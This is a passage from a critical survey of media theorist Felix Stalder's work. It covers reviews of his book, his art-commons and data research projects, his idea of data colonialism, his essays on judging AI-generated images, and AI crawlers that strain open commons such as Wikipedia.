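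In the preface to the English edition, dated July 2017, Stalder conceded that authoritarian tendencies had grown faster than commons over the previous 18 months, citing the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump. He also pointed to Barcelona and Madrid, where candidates from social movements had won the highest offices and wanted "technological sovereignty", meaning that citizens should control the technology they depend on. He left the main text unchanged because he thought an update would falsify the historical record. The two city governments are a small counterweight to Brexit and Trump, but they are a useful addition because the book's purest examples of commons, Wikipedia and free software, never had an old institution to reform.

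### Reviews and the spread of a phrase

Reviewers disagreed mainly about the book's very wide range. In a 2016 German review, which Stalder reposted under *Reviews* on his website, Theo Röhle thought it was brave to look for a common denominator in such varied material, and that it had paid off because the unexpected connections opened new perspectives. Raue (2021), in *Felix Stalder, Kultur der Digitalität*, compared the book to a string of pearls nearly 280 pages long, which could be praise or a complaint.

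The harshest of these reviews is *Felix Stalder, The Digital Condition*, written in English by Herman (2020). She found the prose dense and the examples distracting, and singled out the passages on cosplay and on Alan Turing's early work on calculating machines. She valued the originality of Stalder's description of what it means to be digital, but thought he offered too little evidence, added little to what was known about the dominance of internet companies, and should have been more prescriptive.

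Herman is right about the evidence. Stalder illustrates his claims much more than he tests them. One Eurovision winner shows that a blend of old elements can reach a mass audience, but not how common such blends are. The request for prescriptions is also partly fair. Stalder names the commons as the better path and gives examples, but an encyclopedia offers little guidance on how to run a search engine as a commons.

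Vincent August raised a more theoretical objection in 2021, tracing some of Stalder's tools to cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. The influence is clear in the German magazine article, where Stalder explains the value of a small online gesture using a definition of information from Gregory Bateson, one of the founders of cybernetics. On his website, Stalder replied that he fully agreed the cybernetic framework is limiting today and had combined it with other perspectives for that reason. His reply does not solve the problem. Feedback can explain how a feed adjusts to its users, but not why its owners get to set its goals, and Stalder had faulted Castells for a similar gap.

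The book has nonetheless become a standard reference in German. In 2020 Sebastian Berg, Niklas Rakowski and Thorsten Thiel counted it among five key references in the German-language discussion of digital society. Geiger, in *Philosophical Digitality Research*, credits Stalder with making the concept of digitality prominent. Beck, Nord and Valentin (2021) used the book's title, "Kultur der Digitalität", as the heading for the first part of their theological compendium, *Theologie und Digitalität*, and opened it with an interview with him.

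The education ministers of Germany's federal states also used the phrase in their December 2021 recommendation on teaching and learning in the digital world, which supplemented a 2016 strategy. It suited them because it makes digital education a matter of how people learn and communicate, not just of buying equipment. This is a fair use of Stalder's first two chapters, but it doesn't commit anyone to the third. A minister can want schools to prepare pupils for a "Kultur der Digitalität" without taking a position on who should own the platforms, so the wide use of the phrase is poor evidence that readers accept his politics.

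### How Stalder revised the framework

In the interview recorded in January 2025, Stalder told Sudmann that when he wrote most of the book, in 2015, he regarded the three forms as roughly equal in weight. Now, he said, the algorithmic form "has clearly become dominant".

Stalder still finds the framework suitable for analysing AI. In his view, new things still come from recombining old ones, though increasingly by statistical means. People also still negotiate what counts as good, but more of this now happens within algorithmic systems and among those who work on them. As evidence of the shift, he points to the world's largest companies and richest people, whose fortunes he attributes to these processes.

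Those fortunes show who profits from automated sorting. They are only indirect evidence that it now shapes meaning more than groups do, but other changes since 2015 also suggest this. The student who remixed the finance minister's speech had to edit the video by hand and relied at least partly on friends to spread it. Today a generative model can make the remix, and a feed can deliver it to people who have no connection with anyone involved.

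The revision also brings Stalder closer to the analysis he wanted from Castells in 2006, one that gives ownership and power as much weight as form. He did not tell Sudmann how it affects the choice between post-democracy and commons. In 2016 he could argue that the forms themselves favoured neither side, but that is much harder to argue if the dominant form is the one that depends most on data and computing power, most of which belongs to a few companies.

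## Research on commons, data and generative AI

*The Digital Condition* recommended the commons but offered little advice on how to run one. In January 2017 Stalder began studying artists who were already running commons. He led the project, Creating Commons, at ZHdK, working with Cornelia Sollfrank and Shusha Niederberger. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded it until June 2020, according to ZHdK's *Creating Commons*.

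The team chose 15 long-running art projects with what it called a "double character". Each made a symbolic statement, as art usually does, and also gave people something to use, such as an archive, a technical service, a local space or a school. On its website, Creating Commons, the team defines commons by shared care more than by ownership, so it matters who belongs to the group and whether they want to enlarge, preserve or change the resource. The 2019 Creating Commons exhibition in Berlin included AAAAARG, an online library of texts, and Mz* Baltazar's Lab, a feminist hackspace.

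Feminist servers are a good example of this double character as infrastructure and art. Niederberger wrote about them as digital infrastructure that a community runs together. Suppose a dozen artists rent a machine to host their websites, a mailing list and shared files. They take turns installing updates and making backups, and they decide together who gets an account and what happens if one member harasses another. As infrastructure, the server does the job of a commercial host, probably with more interruptions. As art, it draws attention to maintenance work that customers of a commercial host never see and rules they never discuss. Neither role is worth much without the other, because a server that is always down is a poor example of self-government, and artists who only wanted reliable hosting could buy it.

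The researchers tried to give their own project the same double character. They met the artists for several days at a time, interviewed them on video and put the recordings online under a free licence. Theorists then drew on the interviews for their essays in *Aesthetics of the Commons*, edited by Sollfrank, Stalder and Niederberger (2021). The video archive is useful, but it may not be a commons in the sense of Stalder's earlier books, since the three researchers set the questions and chose the licence themselves. Sollfrank and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the commons as a "thinking tool" instead of a definition that a project has to meet. This helps them notice, for example, who does the maintenance. It is less useful for Stalder's political argument, which needs a clear line between a commons and a platform that merely lets people take part.

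One of the research questions was whether such projects could serve as models for society at large. The selection makes this hard to answer. All 15 projects had lasted, so studying them shows little about why other commons fail, and a dozen people can settle a dispute much faster than Wikipedia's editors can. But the emphasis on care does apply to large commons. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that 65% of its most expensive traffic came from crawlers, programs that copy websites in bulk. It complained that its content was free but its infrastructure was not. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana et al., 2025), a paper with Stalder among its 24 authors, uses these figures to argue that a commons consists of the people who maintain it as much as the material they share. Someone looking after a small feminist server could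 have made the same argument, but probably couldn't explain how to get some of the world's richest companies to pay.

### Data colonialism and data commons

Artists can choose to host their own files, but most data about people originates on systems that belong to someone else. Stalder (2020) addressed this problem in *Data Colonialism and Data Commons*, a talk he gave in New Delhi in January 2020. He asked whether information technology might be a conservative force that helps the powerful stay powerful. He argued that big organisations used to be rigid, but databases have made them flexible. When Amazon's warehouse workers went on strike in Italy and Germany, the company could work around them with no discernible loss of efficiency.

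He called the result data colonialism and compared its economy, government and ideology with those of historical colonialism. Colonizers extracted whatever they could from land and people without regard for the damage, administered people as things, and promised progress while treating any resistance as proof of backwardness. In Stalder's comparison, internet infrastructure takes the place of the land. Companies govern by measuring what people do and ignoring what they think, and they justify this by promising efficiency and connection.

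Some of this colonialism comes from abroad. Facebook offered Indians a free internet connection limited to services it controlled, and India rejected it in 2016. Stalder was more interested in how a country's own elites use the same methods, an idea he took from the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. By his figures, Uber takes 25% of the taxi revenue it handles. If a government responds by backing a national rival that works the same way, the drivers are no better off, and the government may gain access to their data.

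One objection to the comparison with colonialism is that colonial powers seized land by force and enslaved people, whereas most of Facebook's users signed up voluntarily. Stalder acknowledges that the body "is not enslaved" in the digital version. Couldry and Mejias, in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, also focus on the extraction of data for profit. The parallel is stronger on that narrower point, because people who need an app to find work can hardly refuse its terms. But "extraction without real consent" already describes the problem. The word "colonialism" mostly adds moral weight, and Stalder's remedy doesn't depend on it.

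Stalder says that whoever collects data now owns it, with only weak limits from privacy law. He wants the people who produce the data to own it instead, but not individually, because most data records a relation or a transaction between several parties. A taxi trip, for instance, involves a driver, a passenger and a company. The passenger may have a privacy claim to the record of her own journey, but the valuable part is the pattern in a million journeys, which no single passenger can claim.

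Publishing everything as open data is not enough either, because power comes from combining and analysing data, and the firm with the most computers benefits most from a free supply. Stalder therefore proposes that in many cases a community should own its data as a commons, set rules for its use and, if it likes, sell access to outsiders. Drivers in a city could pool their trip records, use them to decide where to wait for passengers, and charge a mapping company for a copy.

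Stalder's warning about open data has held up well. Five years later, Noroozian and colleagues wrote that today's generative AI would not exist without training on the digital commons, which anyone could copy.

The proposal to localise data is weaker. Collective ownership requires a defined collective, and Stalder accepts that this will often mean keeping data within a territory. He cites India's refusal to sign a declaration on the free flow of data at the World Trade Organization as a form of resistance. But a state that keeps data at home can hand it to a favoured domestic company, which is the internal colonialism he describes earlier in the talk. The drivers' pool has a smaller version of the same problem, since passengers helped produce the data and might not want the drivers to sell it. Stalder doesn't explain how either case would settle who belongs to the collective and who makes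 its decisions.

Even a well-governed data pool has to run on computers that someone owns. The article *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* proposes technology that communities govern themselves, but acknowledges that resistance often relies on the firms it opposes.

### A migratory bird and a breathing exercise

From 2021 Stalder's research focused more on what data means than on who owns it. Latent Spaces, his second large project funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation, started from the idea that data is ambiguous at every stage, from collection to final analysis. The team borrowed the term "latent space" from computing and used it to mean a realm where several possibilities coexist before one becomes real. Sollfrank, Niederberger, Gordan Savičić and the duo !Mediengruppe Bitnik explored this in four artistic studies. Alexandre Puttick contributed data science. In *Latent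 Spaces*, Stalder describes his own role as project lead and media theorist.

The best-known result is probably *Infrastructure of a Migratory Bird*, a printed map 1.8 metres square that Stalder made with Savičić and Vladan Joler. It is about the northern bald ibis, a large black bird that died out in central Europe centuries ago and that conservationists have been reintroducing. The map opened in Zurich in October 2022 and was later shown in Belgrade and at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, according to ZHdK's *Latent Spaces*.

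In a 2025 article in the journal *GeoHumanities*, Savičić and Stalder described environments and infrastructures as changing sets of relations that something depends on. Although people usually treat environments as natural and infrastructures as technical, the two overlap for the ibis. In his thesis, Stalder had asked which actors a payment card needed to gain a social function, and he now asked much the same about the ibis's survival.

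Stalder says that mapping helped the authors bring together things that people normally study separately. A map like this is good at showing how many things the bird depends on, but less good at showing which connections matter most. A conservation project that lost half its budget would need survival figures as well as a map to know whether the birds could do without their transmitters or their human helpers. Stalder had met the same problem with the environment of money.

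The ibis also helps to test the claim about ambiguity. If the signal from a bird's transmitter stops moving, the bird may be dead or resting, or it may have lost the device. All three readings are reasonable until someone drives out and looks. But even accurate positions can't settle whether the project is worth its cost, or whether a bird that needs this much help is still wild, because people disagree about the values involved. Latent Spaces is more persuasive about this kind of ambiguity than about the kind caused by missing information.

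Stalder had gone further in an earlier article on data science, *From inter-subjectivity to multi-subjectivity*, arguing that claims to "scientific objectivity" were becoming impossible to sustain and that researchers should state their own position and combine competing accounts. This advice is sensible for a dispute about rewilding, but less so for a factual question such as whether the bird is alive.

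Sollfrank studied data from breathing. In *Contemporaneity in Embodied Data Practices* (2025), she and Stalder combined this study with work on the ibis. Stalder introduces the book by asking what a migratory bird has in common with a person practising pranayama, the breathing exercises of yoga. Both are bodies that produce data as they move or breathe. Unlike the person, who can take off the sensor, the bird never agreed to wear one. This difference is important by the standard of Stalder's New Delhi talk, in which he objected to extraction without consent.

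### Projects in 2026

According to the ZHdK record, funding for Latent Spaces ended on 31 August 2025, although Stalder's website dates the project to 2021–24. An author's note from September 2026 still lists him as its current leader, but the note is probably out of date. His website does not list a funded successor. Some of the work has continued, and in March 2026 Stalder announced that the bird map would be in the Athens exhibition *collapse: data.models.worlds*. He also still takes part in nettime's fediverse server and in Technopolitics.

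Commons were a minor theme in Latent Spaces, mainly in Niederberger's comparison of feminist servers with Mastodon, the best-known fediverse software. Stalder continued to write about them elsewhere. In 2022 he co-edited *From Commons to NFTs*, on the shift in digital art from shared works to tokens that certify ownership. His list of writings on the subject, *Commons*, also includes *Re/Embodied Data*, a project on the measurement of bodies and the planet, so he evidently sees a link. But of his recent works, only the paper he wrote with 23 other people deals with a commons as large as Wikipedia.

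### Judging what AI generates

Stalder's essay "Das Generative der Künstlichen Intelligenz" ("The Generative in Artificial Intelligence") came out on 19 January 2025. The next day he told Sudmann that neither word in "artificial intelligence" is much use for analysis, because nobody quite knows what intelligence is and a technology that takes so much energy and material from nature is only partly artificial. He would rather ask what the systems generate.

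Fritz (2025) observes in *Weltmodelle ordnen* that most people take generativity to mean content. Stalder argues that, besides text and pictures, AI generates new kinds of claims to knowledge, such as an answer that arrives "as an oracular pronouncement from a black box". He says it also creates dependence, since researchers who build their work on commercial models can do only what those models permit. It produces ideology too, he argues, as when the industry responds to its own energy use by promising that a much better AI will later repair the climate.

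This list is useful because people can investigate every item without first defining intelligence. A power station's emissions are the same whether or not the model it supplies understands anything. But Stalder goes too far when he says that none of his questions depends on how intelligent the systems are. Whether a researcher should trust a model's answer about an unfamiliar molecule depends on whether the model has learned something general about chemistry or is repeating phrases from similar cases. The effects on jobs and on the ranking of academic fields also depend largely on what the models can do.

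The essay in *Subjectivity* is mostly about images. It begins with the controversy over a picture of an "Indian" female pope that Google's Gemini model had generated. Stalder argues that such a picture is a new variation on patterns in data, not a representation of the outside world, so it makes little sense to call it true or false. He argues that viewers should ask whether they think the picture is good or bad, and whether they like the world it presents as possible.

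This works for the pope. No Indian woman has ever been pope, few people would take the picture as evidence that one had, and an argument about whether one should be is more interesting than a correction.

Stalder's distinction works less well for another set of Gemini images. Users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War and received, among others, Black men and Asian women in Wehrmacht uniforms. The Week's *Artificial history* argued that Google had tried to make the past fit modern values and had only erased real crimes. The pictures are bad largely because they are false, since they misrepresent who fought for a racist regime. A defender of Stalder who called them simply bad would therefore be making a moral judgement that depends on a factual one, and Stalder's distinction leaves out that dependence.

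It also matters how people use a picture. *Those aren't your memories* (Weinstock, 2025) discusses a generated portrait, published by lifestyle magazines in 2023, of the family that Jennifer Aniston and Brad Pitt might have had. The portrait illustrated a life that never happened, so Stalder's approach fits it well. DSI's *How Generative AI Is Changing Our Picture of the Past* reports that Roland Meyer, a professor of digital cultures in Zurich, is concerned with a harder case, in which AI fills gaps in the historical archive with plausible pictures. There may be no photograph of the event to compare the generated picture with.

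Meyer's other research gives Stalder some support, since it suggests that viewers sometimes judge images in the way Stalder recommends. Meyer told UZH News that some people who shared AI images of disasters said they didn't care whether the photos were genuine, because the suffering was real and the pictures expressed what they felt. But rescuers who use such images to decide where to send a boat need to know whether the flooded street exists.

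The argument is also limited to images and similar material. AI systems now produce mathematical proofs that computers check, and whether these proofs are correct does not depend on anyone's view of the world.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit* (September 2026), Stalder returned to images and their influence on public debate. He writes that AI is not taking over the public sphere, because it "is not and will not become" autonomous, and people use it to push debate in the direction they want. Meyer describes examples that fit this, including Donald Trump sharing an AI image of himself as pope and Germany's far-right AfD party using the technology. Stalder is right that people are responsible for how they use AI, but he doesn't need to predict that it will never be autonomous to make that point. A system that pursues a goal for days without supervision is autonomous in an important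 sense even if a person chose the goal, and that person would still be responsible for what it does.

### Ethics guidelines and the open web

Stalder has little faith in guidelines for ethical AI. He told Sudmann that his lawyer friends like to say ethics is for people who don't want to be punished when someone catches them cheating. He sees AI development as an extractive industry that moves wealth to a few people, who then gain political power, and he doubts that "sprinkling ethical dust on top" will restrain it. He still thinks ethical debate is worth having in the long run, because society will eventually need shared ideas about these systems.

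His evidence is how crawlers treat robots.txt, a file in which a website can ask them to stay away from some or all of its pages. Compliance is voluntary. He says search engines generally seemed to respect the file, but many AI crawlers ignore it and may fetch the same material thousands of times.

The comparison with search engines partly undermines his explanation. Google was also a profit-seeking company that relied on other people's content, yet it apparently followed a voluntary rule for years, so extractive businesses don't always break such rules. A more likely explanation is that search engines sent visitors to the sites they copied, which gave both sides something to lose. A chatbot that answers the question itself sends far fewer visitors. Voluntary norms may therefore work when companies lose something by breaking them, and a guideline could become more effective if regulators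 or customers penalized violations. Guidelines can also form the basis of later laws.

Noroozian and colleagues similarly propose technical standards that distinguish AI crawlers from search engines and web archives, since blocking all crawlers also shuts out historians and scientists. Following Ostrom, they ask for clear boundaries and suitable sanctions. Without sanctions, a more precise request would probably work no better than robots.txt.

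They also worry that the commons may run short of contributors. One study they cite found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. The comparison makes it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the fall. It doesn't show how much useful knowledge was lost, because some of the missing questions may have been repeats. But if people stop contributing, AI developers also lose a source of new training data.

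The kind of commons Stalder has most often praised has difficulty setting boundaries. Ostrom's groups could limit who used a pasture, while Wikipedia and free software let anyone use their work for any purpose, including training a commercial model. Noroozian and colleagues point out that the standard Creative Commons licences were meant to spread material and do not let authors say what kind of use they want. A commons could restrict use, or charge large companies as Stalder suggested in New Delhi, but this would make it less open, and someone would have to decide which users count as companies. The paper leaves this unresolved and suggests public infrastructure and an "AI commons" as an alternative, without saying who would pay for the computers.
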